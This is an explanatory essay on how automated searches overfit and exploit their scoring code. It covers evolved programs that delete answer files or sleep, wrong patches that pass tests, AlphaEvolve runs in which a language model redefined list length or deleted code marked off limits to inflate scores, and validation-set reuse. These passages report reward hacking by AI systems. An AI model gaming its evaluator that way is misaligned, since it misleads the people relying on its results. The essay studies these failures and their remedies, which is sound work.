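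A table of patients can have the same problem. Suppose a clerk builds the clinic's dataset by alternating records from the cancer ward and routine check-ups, starting with the cancer ward, and numbers them in order from 1. Every ill patient then has an odd number. If the grammar allows a condition on the record number, the search finds a rule that is right for 100% of patients. Shuffling the records before choosing a held-out sample doesn't help, because each patient keeps their number, so the rule is also right for 100% of the held-out patients. It fails with the first new patients, whose numbers depend on when they arrive.

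In the clinic, the designer can delete the record number, but Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune could not have deleted the networks' information about the last reward, because an animal needs it to learn what is poisonous. Instead, they presented the objects in random order, which removed the pattern.

Simple checks can expose this kind of fault. One is to look at the order of the data. If food and poison are equally likely each time, a series of 20 objects will alternate perfectly about once in 500,000 times. Another is to scramble the input the rule is supposed to use. If the clinic shuffles the marker readings among its patients and the rule's score stays the same, the rule isn't using the blood test. A network that ignores the objects would fail this check. The asthma rule would pass, because it does use the patient's history of asthma, and so would a program that predicts cost.

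Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how often such cases occur. But they write that the most common surprise in the field is probably a difference between what researchers meant to select and what they selected. Researchers noticed the alternating case partly because the winning networks were so small that their success made no sense. A larger network could have used the same trick while carrying hundreds of connections that did nothing, and the researchers would have had no reason to question its success based on its size.

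## How do searches exploit the code that scores them?

The networks that alternated between eating and abstaining exploited a pattern in their data, and the code that totalled their rewards was correct. Sometimes the scoring code itself has a flaw. An evaluator exploit needs one case that the code fails to check, such as a failed calculation or a missing file, and one candidate that triggers it. Ordinary selection then spreads the exploit.

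### How one exploit fills a population

Suppose the clinic evolves arithmetic formulas, and its scoring code again drops any patient for whom a formula fails. The best formula that works for every patient scores 90%. A mutation then produces a formula containing the logarithm of (22 − age), which is undefined for anyone aged 22 or over, so the code scores it only on the three younger patients. All three are well and the formula outputs "well" for each, so it scores 100%.

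No formula can score higher, so this one never loses a comparison. If the program chooses each parent by drawing four candidates from a population of 500 and keeping the best, as Žegklitz and Pošík's program did, the new formula wins about four of the next 500 selections. There is a 2% chance that it wins none and dies out. If all offspring inherit the logarithm intact, the expected number of copies goes from 4 to 16, 60, 200 and 436, and the sixth generation contains almost nothing else. Crossover and mutation slow this spread. If they destroy the logarithm in half of the offspring, the exploit levels off at about 46% of the population after a dozen generations. In both cases the search returns a formula with the exploit, because it returns the highest-scoring formula.

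The search also stops improving how the formula uses the blood marker, which is the part the clinic wanted. As long as the logarithm guarantees a perfect score, a formula that uses the marker well scores no higher than one that uses it badly.

An exploit also differs from a lucky score because it can recur on new data. If the same code scores the formula on held-out patients, it again skips everyone aged 22 or over and reports a score near 100%.

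### Empty lists and deleted files

Lehman and colleagues include several real cases in their collection of surprises from digital evolution. Three involve GenProg, a tool that evolves repairs for faulty software. Its usual fitness function is the number of tests the repaired program passes.

In one evaluation, researchers gave GenProg a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

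In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was clearly broken. One program had deleted the files, and the scoring code gave full marks when it had nothing to compare. The deletion also raised the other programs' scores, so the exploit didn't have to spread by inheritance.

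In the third case, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers eventually stopped these exploits by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour. The natural repairs are simple once someone knows the problem. They can check that the sorted list contains the same numbers as the input, keep the answer files where candidates cannot write to them, and limit elapsed time instead of processor time.

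Fixing one exploit can also lead to another. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to study digital organisms whose replication did not speed up, so his system tested each mutant in isolation and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication sped up anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and organisms had evolved to stop replicating whenever they received them. Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. Organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some passed the test and replicated faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing organisms that replicated faster than their ancestors.

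First-hand reports like these show that exploits happen and how each one worked. They can't show how often exploits happen, because nobody counted the runs without exploits or the exploits that went unnoticed. Researchers looked into these cases because the results were absurd, but a fault that raised a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 93% would probably be mistaken for a real improvement.

### How often is a passing program wrong?

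Program repair provides better evidence of how often searches exploit their scoring code, because researchers often check whether the accepted repairs are correct. A repair tool starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It searches for a code change, called a patch, that makes the program pass every test.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the reported successes of GenProg and two similar patch-generation tools. Most of the patches gave wrong outputs even on the test inputs, and were accepted only because the evaluation code had errors. The overwhelming majority were incorrect and amounted to deleting part of the program. Qi and colleagues then built a tool that could only delete code, and it found at least as many correct patches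 as the earlier tools.

Deleting code can be enough to pass tests that check that a feature no longer fails but not that it still works. Such a patch is useless as a repair, but it can expose a weakness in the tests. *E-APR* (2020) cites an analysis of wrong patches that only removed code, in which 95.8% of cases revealed a test problem that mattered to the developers.

Later studies covered more tools. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) reports a manual check of patches from three tools. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) collects patches from 14 tools, along with verdicts from earlier research. *Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair* (2024) and *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) give rates for tools that use a language model to write patches.

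| Source of the figure | Tools | Patches checked | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, citing Qi and colleagues | GenProg and two others | Patches reported as successes | 92–98% |
| *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* | Three tools | 84 | 73%, with another 14% unclear |
| Ye and colleagues | 14 tools | 638 | 60% |
| *Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair* | One language-model tool | 210 | 14% |
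| *What's in a Benchmark?* | Three tools on a benchmark of real software issues | Patches that passed the tests | 7.8% on average |

The verdicts behind these figures are sometimes unreliable. Ye and colleagues found that ten of the 257 patches that earlier researchers had called correct were wrong. Three tools also produced the same patch for a charting program, which one team called correct, a second called wrong and a third could not decide on. After discussion, the second and third teams agreed that it was correct.

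The rates for language models may be much lower because the models generate better candidates. They are trained on a great deal of human code, so their edits are less likely than random ones to delete the feature. But the studies used different bugs and tests, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the tools.

Weak tests still let wrong patches through. The benchmark in the last row is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that its scoring code runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. A patch can therefore break something that other files test and still count as a success. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stronger tests for the same benchmark. Of 100 patches that passed the old tests and failed the new ones, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete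 fixes. However, for 53 of the 500 issues, the stronger tests require details specific to the developers' solution and may reject a different but correct one.

Only some of these wrong patches exploit the evaluator the way the sorting program did. Tests cover a small sample of possible inputs, so a patch can pass them and be wrong elsewhere for the same reason that a lucky rule fails on new patients. The rates include both these failures and those caused by real gaps in what the tests check. They also don't carry over directly to classifiers, because a classifier's training set may contain 400 labelled cases, while a software fault may come with a single failing test.

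### New tests need correct answers

More tests could help, but generating them automatically is difficult because of what software engineers call the oracle problem. A program can generate thousands of inputs, but each test also needs the correct output, and the program under repair is not a reliable source for it.

*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) illustrates how a generated test can preserve a fault, using a calculator that adds correctly unless the first number is 10, in which case it subtracts. A typical test generator runs the current program and records its output as the expected result. For 5 + 5 it records 10, which is a useful test. For 10 + 8 it records 2, so a repaired program can pass that test only by keeping the fault.

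Yu and colleagues tried to filter out such tests. Their method adds the generated tests one by one and reruns the repair tool each time. If the tool can no longer find a patch, the method discards the new test, because it probably contradicts the original ones. They applied this to Nopol, a tool that repairs conditions in Java programs. Its patches resemble the rules in the clinic's grammar. For example, Nopol may have to work out that a condition should be "x above 0 and x below 8".

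Nopol found patches for 42 of 224 faults, but Yu and colleagues judged only two of them correct. In 19 cases, the generated tests showed that the patch broke something that had worked before. Adding these tests reduced the damage in 16 of the 19. It helped much less with the 13 patches that repaired the fault only partly, of which two improved, two got worse and nine stayed the same. The oracle problem predicts this difference, because the recorded outputs are correct where the program already worked and wrong where it needs to change. Another 14 patches were wrong in ways that no generated test revealed.

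Ye and colleagues generated tests from a human-fixed version of each program, which supplied the correct answers. The tests caught 274 (72%) of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had judged wrong, and wrongly rejected six of the 257 judged correct. This helps researchers compare repair tools, but it requires a correct version of the program, which someone who needs a repair tool doesn't have.

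Tests written by language models also contain mistakes or miss cases. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), 229 patches written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed tests that another tool had generated, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the real tests. With GPT-4o, the share was 33%.

Some checks can be run without knowing the correct output, because they test for things that no correct program should do. *Astor* (2018) describes a tool, Opad, that runs patched programs on generated inputs and rejects any patch that causes a crash or a memory error. It filtered out 321 of 427 wrong patches, about 75%. The programs were written in C, where careless edits often cause memory errors, so the figure may be lower in memory-safe languages.

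For the clinic, the oracle problem is a lack of diagnoses. A program can generate a million patients with an age and a marker reading, but it can't determine which of them are ill. If it uses the current best rule to diagnose them, that rule scores 100% on those patients.

### When a language model writes the candidates

The newest searches use a language model, rather than random edits, to change programs. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system of this kind, the user provides a starting program and an evaluation function. The model proposes changes to the program, and higher-scoring versions become the basis for more changes.

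In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 11 mathematicians were given access to AlphaEvolve for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments. The system could not edit the evaluation function, but it controlled the function's input. One mathematician found that a program had returned a custom list type that redefined "length", so any evaluation code that checked the list's length would get whatever value the program had defined.

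Before each experiment, an automated critic scanned the set-up for kinds of exploit that AlphaEvolve's developers had seen before. Bäuerle and colleagues consider it a valuable safety net, but the search went on to write thousands of new programs, and exploits remained common. The mathematicians closed the remaining loopholes by trial and error. They ran short experiments, looked at pictures of the resulting constructions, changed the scoring and started again. Some added a second score, such as a count of violated constraints. The evidence comes mainly from interviews and messages, so it supports calling exploits common but doesn't give a rate, even though the number of experiments is known.

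Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* and found that it sometimes exploited approximations in the scoring code. For example, a problem may require a function that is positive everywhere, but if the code checks only a finite set of points, a function that dips below zero between them can still pass. A finer grid leaves smaller gaps, but only a mathematical argument about the values between the points can rule out such dips.

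When a language model processes a long text, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in the KV cache. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that choose which tokens' results to keep, so that the model can discard most of the cache and still answer questions about the text.

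Two of four runs produced programs that scored 95.6 on a test that required them to discard 88% of the cache. The score with nothing discarded was 95.7. Poudel and colleagues found this suspicious, inspected the output and saw that both programs kept every token. The original code put the most important tokens at the end of a list and then kept only those. The language model had deleted the five characters that shortened the list. The evaluator didn't check how many tokens a program returned, so both programs scored well without compressing anything.

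With the five characters restored, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, and the second score is worse than those of most existing methods. The method that Poudel and colleagues eventually recommend scores 84.6. Ranking the tokens well doesn't improve the score of a program that keeps them all, so selection had presumably stopped favouring good rankings.

The exploit reappeared in a longer run. In round 1,073, that search found a program that didn't use the exploit and scored 90.7 in a slightly easier setting. In round 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 replaced it as the best. The language model had again removed the five characters, this time from a part of the code that a comment marked as off limits. The restriction wasn't in the prompt, and the software that applied the edits didn't enforce it. The search didn't keep the earlier program, so Poudel and colleagues had to go back to round 1,073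 to report it.

### Checking the output and reading the program

Poudel and colleagues' main fix was to count the returned tokens at every stage of the evaluation. If a program returns the wrong number, the evaluator now marks its output invalid and doesn't measure its quality. A quality score alone wouldn't catch a program that keeps every token, because such a program does answer the questions well. They also recommend stating in the prompt which code the model may edit, and having the software reject any other edit.

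An output check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but somebody has to think of it. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, propose a more general safeguard. After a program is scored, a separate language-model agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. The search does not use flagged programs as parents, so their exploits cannot spread the way the clinic's logarithm did.

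They tested this on a standard puzzle, in which 26 circles must fit in a unit square without overlapping and the sum of their radii must be as large as possible. The best known human result is 2.634. Without the checking agent, the stronger of two language models produced programs with scores above ten billion. The agent flagged 7.8% of the stronger model's programs in one set-up and 16.6% in another, where the model could also consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none of the weaker model's programs.

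Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit the scoring more often. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, since it comes from one puzzle, two models and two runs of each set-up. The weaker model did all the checking, and the rates count only the cases it flagged.

The checking agent did not clearly lead to better solutions. Ishibashi and colleagues also reported the best results of the unchecked runs after discarding every score above 3. Without the database, the stronger model's best valid score was 2.63599 with or without the agent. With the database, it was slightly lower with the agent (2.63110) than without it (2.63599). For the weaker model, the agent used part of the budget but found nothing to exclude, and the best scores were lower with it.

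Geometry justifies the cut-off. Circles that don't overlap in a square of area 1 have a total area of at most 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so 26 radii cannot add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. A single line of code can therefore reject a score of ten billion, but not a score of 2.65 from circles that overlap so slightly that the evaluator fails to detect it. A reader of the code may be worth using for such cases.

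### What a narrow grammar prevents

Many of these exploits depend on what the candidate programs could do. A rule in the toy clinic grammar can compare an age or a marker reading with a number and combine the results with AND and OR. The grammar can't generate a command to delete a file, sleep, redefine "length" or edit the scoring code. Exploits that need such commands are therefore impossible however long the search runs, and the designer doesn't have to foresee them.

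A richer language offers less of this protection. Kumar and colleagues' CLIPPER writes its rules as Python functions, and Python can open files, so safety depends on where the functions run and what they can access. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) notes a related problem in program repair, where a richer search space contains more correct patches but may make them harder to distinguish from wrong ones that pass the tests.

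Even a narrow grammar leaves a search some ways to exploit the code that scores it, mostly where a calculation has no proper answer. In one case from Lehman and colleagues' collection, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The simulation gave high scores for low forces on the aircraft. Evolution almost immediately found controllers that produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero and the simulation recorded a perfect landing. A grammar that allows multiplication can produce numbers this large, and one that allows division or logarithms can produce expressions with no value.

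The toy grammar has no arithmetic, but a search can still exploit the arithmetic in the scoring code. Suppose the clinic maximises precision, the share of flagged patients who are ill. "Marker above 60" flagged 18 of the 100 patients in the records, 14 of them ill, so its precision is 78%. The rule "marker above 60 AND marker below 20" flags nobody, so its precision is zero divided by zero. If the programmer avoided a crash by setting that result to 1, this contradictory rule gets the highest possible score.

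Missing data can have a similar effect. Suppose 40 of the 100 patients never had the blood test, and a marker rule gives no output for them. If the scoring code subtracts the number of wrong outputs from 100, it counts those 40 missing outputs as correct. A marker rule that is wrong about six of the other 60 patients then scores 94. An age rule that is wrong about eight of all 100 patients scores 92 and loses, although it gives an output for everyone and a larger share of its outputs are correct (92%, against 90% for the marker rule).

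The clinic can guard against this by requiring one valid answer per patient and treating every failure as the worst possible result, as Žegklitz and Pošík did with formulas that broke down. Before the search starts, it can also test its scoring code on rules it knows are useless: one that never flags anyone, one that flags everyone, one that contradicts itself and one that fails on most patients. If any of them scores near the top, the code needs repair. There are only 7,212 rules of up to three conditions, so the clinic could even score them all and read the highest-scoring ones.

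## What does held-out evaluation catch, and what does it miss?

Suppose the clinic has repaired its scoring code and set aside 200 patients whose data the search never used. The clinic can score one finished rule on them to estimate how well the rule will perform, or it can score several rules and keep the best.

If the clinic fixed the rule before looking at these patients, the rule's score on them will be right on average, however many rules the search tried. If the rule's true accuracy is 85%, the score has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so it will usually fall between 80% and 90%.

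Using held-out scores to choose a classifier brings back the inflation that comes from picking the highest of many scores. If the clinic scores 20 finalists that are all 85% accurate, and their errors are independent, the highest score is nearly 90% on average.

Scores can also be good enough to pick the best rule even when they are all too high. If the 200 patients happen to be easy to diagnose and every finalist scores five points too high, the clinic still picks the right rule but expects it to perform better than it will.

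### A validation set for evolved classifiers

Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues (2006), in *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure*, tested whether a validation set improves the choice of classifier. They evolved arithmetic expressions as classifiers on six datasets. They divided each dataset into ten parts, ran the search on nine and tested the result on the tenth. They did ten runs for each held-out part, so every setting had 100 runs per dataset. Each run kept a population of 1,000 for 100 generations.

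In the baseline setting, the program returned the expression with the lowest training error. In the second setting, it held out a third of the training data as a validation set and returned the expression with the lowest validation error. In each generation, it validated only the expressions that no other expression beat on both size and training error, because scoring the whole population would have made it too likely that an expression got a low validation error by chance.

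The third setting used parsimony pressure, a preference for smaller expressions, but only to break ties in training error. The fourth combined the validation set with parsimony pressure.

On the breast-cancer data, combining a validation set with parsimony pressure cut the average expression from 83.4 nodes (operations and inputs) to 6.5, while test error barely changed, from 3.4% to 3.3%. The validation set alone cut the size to 34.2 nodes, and parsimony pressure alone cut it to 22.0. On German Credit, the combination cut the average from 175 nodes to 55.

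It didn't make the classifiers more accurate, though. The table compares the baseline with the combined setting.

| Dataset | Baseline: training error | Baseline: test error | Combined: validation error | Combined: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.7% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| Contraceptive choice | 26.3% | 31.2% | 29.6% | 32.1% |
| German Credit | 22.7% | 29.3% | 26.7% | 29.6% |
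| Radar signals | 4.1% | 10.5% | 7.5% | 11.0% |
| Diabetes | 19.9% | 25.2% | 22.4% | 25.1% |
| Spam | 12.8% | 13.6% | 13.5% | 13.9% |

Test error never fell by more than a tenth of a point, and it rose slightly on four datasets. The benefit was a much shorter expression with about the same accuracy, which matters if a doctor has to read it.

The winner's validation error was a better estimate of test error than the baseline's training error, but it was still too low. On most of the datasets, it underestimated test error by about half as much as the training error did. Gagné and colleagues suggest that the program still compared too many expressions on the validation set, so some winners fitted it by chance.

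The numbers are consistent with that explanation. The German Credit validation set held about 300 cases, so chance moves one expression's error by about 2.6 points. The winner's validation error was 2.9 points below its test error, roughly the gap expected for the best of four or five independent, equally good expressions. The program scored expressions from 100 generations, but many were probably close relatives whose validation errors chance shifted in similar ways.

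### When withholding data costs more than it saves

Holding out cases for validation leaves fewer for the search to learn from. Žegklitz and Pošík measured this trade-off for grammatical evolution on four classification and two regression datasets (regression means predicting a number instead of a class). They compared nine methods, running each 96 times on every dataset.

The standard method used all the training data both to drive the search and to choose the final expression. A method called backwarding used half the training data to drive the search and the other half to choose the expression. Another method also split the data in half, but its fitness function combined the error on one half with the difference between the errors on the two halves.

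The remaining methods changed the training cases during the run, for the same reason as Fitzgerald and Ryan's resampling. Žegklitz and Pošík tried three versions:

- One random case in each generation.
- One random case in about 60% of generations, and all the cases in the rest.
- A random number of randomly chosen cases in each generation.

They ran each version with and without a validation set to choose the final expression. The table gives the median test error on three of the classification datasets. Only the results in the backwarding row used a validation set.

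| Method | Cluster in cluster (artificial) | Half-kernel (artificial) | Breast masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.5% | 18.8% | 7.6% |
| Backwarding | 9.4% | 24.6% | 8.2% |
| Random number of cases | 9.9% | 26.7% | 19.3% |
| One case in 60% of generations | 28.6% | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| One case in every generation | 31.9% | 26.7% | 31.0% |

The standard method was the best, or statistically tied for the best, on all six datasets. Adding a validation set to a sampling method significantly improved results only once, when the method used a random number of cases to predict the area burned by forest fires. That is a regression problem, so a validation set never significantly improved a classifier in these experiments. Backwarding was significantly worse than the standard method on both artificial datasets in the table.

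The main reason seems to be that there was little overfitting to prevent. On the cluster-in-cluster data, the standard method's median error was 5.4% on the training data and 5.5% on the test data. Its expressions had only about 11 nodes, and the grammar's only constants were 1 and −1, so they had little room to fit individual cases. Backwarding halved the number of cases used to guide the search, from 868 to 434. Its expressions had a median error of 9.5% even on the training data, so the search had found worse rules. In Gagné and colleagues' German Credit runs, by contrast, the expressions were much larger, and training and test error differed by 6.6 points.

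Scoring on a single case has a different drawback. Each rule is either right or wrong about that case, so its fitness can take only two values. If their mistakes are independent, a rule that is right for 95% of patients and one that is right for 70% tie in about two generations out of three. Selection therefore separates good rules from mediocre ones slowly.

Earlier studies found that random sampling reduced overfitting and that the standard method did poorly. Žegklitz and Pošík conclude that the benefit depends on the data. They tried only an even split of the data between the search and the validation set, and a smaller validation set might have hurt the search less.

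### Programs that pass every training case

Training scores can't help choose between rules that all score 100%. Sobania (2021), in *On the Generalizability of Programs Synthesized by Grammar-Guided Genetic Programming*, studied this problem on seven programming tasks. The search used a grammar to evolve programs from examples of inputs and correct outputs, with a population of 3,000 over 100 generations. Such a search usually stops at the first program that gets every training case right.

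Sobania compared three ways of selecting parents. One of them, lexicase selection, goes through the training cases in random order. At each case it discards every remaining candidate that does worse than the best, until one is left. A program that solves a few unusual cases can therefore become a parent even if its average score is low.

On problems with few possible outputs, such as true or false, programs evolved with lexicase selection passed the training cases but did poorly on unseen ones. On one such problem, they were also longer than programs from the other two selection methods and used branches and loops more heavily.

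It makes sense that yes/no problems are the most vulnerable, since they have the fewest possible outputs. A program that guesses between two outputs matches all 20 training cases about once in a million tries, and a large search can make that many. With ten possible outputs, the chance is one in 10²⁰.

Sobania also found a remedy that doesn't need a validation set, so all the examples remain available for training. The search continues past the first perfect program, collects more and returns the smallest. This improved performance on unseen cases.

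### How repeated use wears out a validation set

Designers usually run a search, look at the validation score, change the grammar or the fitness function, and run the search again. Each change makes the final rule depend a little more on the particular patients in the validation set.

In the worst case, this inflates the validation score far more than choosing the best of several rules does. Suppose the clinic has 200 validation patients, half of them ill, and 400 rules that answer at random. The designer scores each rule and reverses the answers of any that score below 50%. Each rule now matches about 53% of these patients' diagnoses. The designer then combines all 400 rules by majority vote. Their small advantages add up, so the vote scores about 87% on the validation set, but it is still right for only half of new patients. The best single rule would have scored only about 60% on the same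 validation set.

In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to limit this. The designer submits rules to a program and never sees the held-out data. The program compares each rule's training score with its held-out score. If the two are close, it reports only the training score, which tells the designer very little about the held-out patients. If they are far apart, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. Only these noisy answers use up the held-out data, and the program stops after a fixed number of them.

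This would defeat the voting trick. Most of the 400 rules score within a few points of 50% on both sets, so the program would usually report the training score, and the designer couldn't tell which rules had done slightly better than chance on the held-out patients. The noise also makes the answers less precise, so the method needs a large held-out set.

Ordinary reuse of a test set seems to do much less harm than the voting trick. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) report in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* that Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found little evidence of substantial overfitting in machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants can test their models against the same public test set many times. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for well-known image benchmarks. Models were less accurate on the new images, but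 their ranking hardly changed. If years of reuse had produced the best scores, the leading models should have lost their lead, so the drop probably came mostly from differences between the old and new images.

These findings come from large test sets and from people who were mostly trying to build good models. A clinic that runs an automated search on data from 200 patients has less protection.

### How often does tuning pick a worse model?

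Research on automated machine learning tools provides more direct measurements. These tools try many settings of a learning method, such as the maximum depth of a tree, and keep the setting with the best validation score. Schneider and colleagues call it overtuning when the final choice performs worse on new data than a setting the tool had ranked first earlier in the search.

Relative overtuning is the test performance lost during tuning divided by the most that tuning could have gained. Suppose the first setting has a test error of 20%. The tool later switches to a setting with a test error of 15%, and finally to one that looks better on the validation set but has a test error of 16%. Tuning could have gained five points but lost one of them, so the relative overtuning is 0.2. A value above 1 means that the final setting has a higher test error than the first.

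Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs. About 60% of runs had no overtuning, 70% had less than 0.1, and about 10% had more than 1. These shares leave out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning hardly improved the test score, because dividing by such a small gain would make the measure unstable. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and over 15% did worse than their starting point.

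In an analysis of 14,400 runs that each tried 500 random settings, using 5,000 cases instead of 500 nearly halved the odds of any overtuning. Repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over 25 different splits, cut the odds by 38% compared with a single validation set. Flexible learning methods were more vulnerable. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for a simple weighted sum. More tuning also raised the odds, but the effect levelled off.

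When overtuning occurred, it was less than half as large with log loss as with accuracy. Log loss increases as a classifier gives less probability to the correct class, so it uses more information from each case than accuracy, which only counts correct answers.

One of their results shows that a validation score can become a worse estimate of test performance and still lead to a slightly better choice of setting. Some tools draw a new random split of the data for each setting, so that no setting benefits from the same lucky split throughout. In runs that used a single validation set and the AUC, this increased the gap between the winner's validation and test scores by about 0.055, but it also improved the winner's test score, measured relative to the best setting the run had tried, by about 0.006.

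Holding out additional data for the final choice is not always worthwhile. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Julien-Charles Lévesque in which this made the final models worse because it left less data for tuning. Žegklitz and Pošík's backwarding had the same problem.

### What does choosing on the test set do to a comparison?

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, audited their own tool, Orcetra, which tries different models and settings for a fixed time, here 60 seconds. Orcetra had scored every candidate on the test set and reported the best score, while its two competitors chose their models on training data and used the test set once. Orcetra won on 57% of 513 datasets.

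Zhang and Zhao then changed Orcetra to choose on a validation set, enforced the time limit and gave all three tools equal computing power. On the 143 datasets they reran, Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and it was no longer significantly better than either competitor.

Choosing on the test set was only a small part of the problem. When they scored the same searches with and without it on 104 datasets, it accounted for 4.8 percentage points of Orcetra's share of wins. They attribute most of the remaining drop to unequal computing time. Orcetra had been using a median of 120 seconds instead of 60, so switching to held-out evaluation alone would have left the comparison unfair.

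Across 79 classification datasets, choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.27 points on average. On two thirds of them it made no difference, because the validation set picked the same model, and the largest effect was 3.25 points. The usual formula for independent candidates had predicted 1.30 points. The real candidates shared much of their luck, as similar rules from one grammar do. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the formula, which measures the excess over an average candidate and not over one that a validation set has already chosen.)

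The effect in Gagné and colleagues' experiments was about ten times as large on German Credit. A typical test set in Zhang and Zhao's experiments held 6,000 cases, while the German Credit validation set held about 300. That difference alone makes chance errors four to five times smaller in Zhang and Zhao's tests. Zhang and Zhao studied one tool on one machine, so their exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the small average effect they found fits the evidence from Kaggle, and it can still decide a contest whose leading models are a tenth of a point apart.

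Other recent work finds larger problems when data is scarce. In *Causal Data Augmentation for Robust Fine-Tuning of Tabular Foundation Models*, a 2026 paper on generating extra training data, the generator with the highest median validation score was among the weakest on the test set. *OmicsGBench* (2026) tests neural networks on molecular data. For one family of networks, the ten configurations with the best validation scores had widely varying test scores. The paper therefore also averages the predictions of all ten. This raised the average test score for most models, although most of the gains were within the normal variation between splits.

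*GeNeX* (2026) points out that researchers can use the same validation set within a single project to decide when to stop training each network, which networks to keep, and then which of those to combine. Each decision can exploit the same chance patterns, so counting only the final candidates understates how much the researchers have used the data.

### 2,500 classifier designs for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind combined an automated search with test data that deliberately differed from the training data. They built probes to flag harmful requests to the company's language model, Gemini. Probes are small classifiers that take as input the numbers Gemini computes internally while it processes a prompt. Running them takes very little extra computation because Gemini computes those numbers anyway.

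The researchers used AlphaEvolve, the program-writing system from the earlier mathematical examples, to search for better probe designs. It started from an attention probe, which gives each part of the prompt a weight and averages the results. AlphaEvolve then wrote about 2,500 designs in ordinary program code, which is far less restricted than a grammar of rules. It scored each design by its validation error after training.

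Under the weighting the researchers used at the time, the search closed about half the gap in test error between the attention probe and a perfect score. But the evolved designs improved less on the test sets than their validation errors had suggested. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early drop in validation error came partly from lucky seeds. A seed sets the random numbers a probe starts training with, so the same design can perform better or worse depending on the seed. A search that trains each design only once can keep an average design that had a lucky seed. The researchers reduced this noise by training each design with several seeds.

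They also measured the effect of seeds by training each of their main designs with 100 seeds and keeping the one with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical seed, this lowered the weighted test error by a mean of 0.8 percentage points and a median of 0.3, though it made the test error slightly worse for one design. The best seed on the test set was often much better than the chosen one. Across the ten designs in their detailed results, choosing by validation error achieved only about a third of the improvement available in hindsight, although some of that improvement would be luck on the test set. The choice of design mattered far more than the choice of seed. The difference between the best and the simplest design was over ten times the median gain from choosing a seed.

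The researchers deliberately made the test sets differ from the training data. They trained the probes mainly on short prompts and used other short prompts to set each probe's alarm threshold, but some test prompts were close to a million tokens long. The harmless short prompts were all non-coding requests in the validation set and all coding requests in the test set. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

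The table shows why this was useful. The last column is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts count most. It uses a later weighting than the one that guided AlphaEvolve.

| Probe | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmful short prompts missed | Harmful long prompts missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
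| Linear, averages over the prompt | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Attention, the starting design | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| Highest scores anywhere in the prompt, 20 detectors | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| AlphaEvolve, early design | 0.2% | 1.1% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.4% |

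On short prompts, the attention probe looks about as good as the final evolved design, so a random held-out sample of short prompts would have given no reason to prefer one to the other. On long prompts, the attention probe missed 88% of the harmful requests, because averaging dilutes a short request in a very long text. The probe with 20 detectors flagged 82% of harmless long prompts at a threshold that worked on short ones. It adds up the highest score that each detector finds anywhere in the prompt, and a longer prompt gives every detector more chances of a high score by accident.

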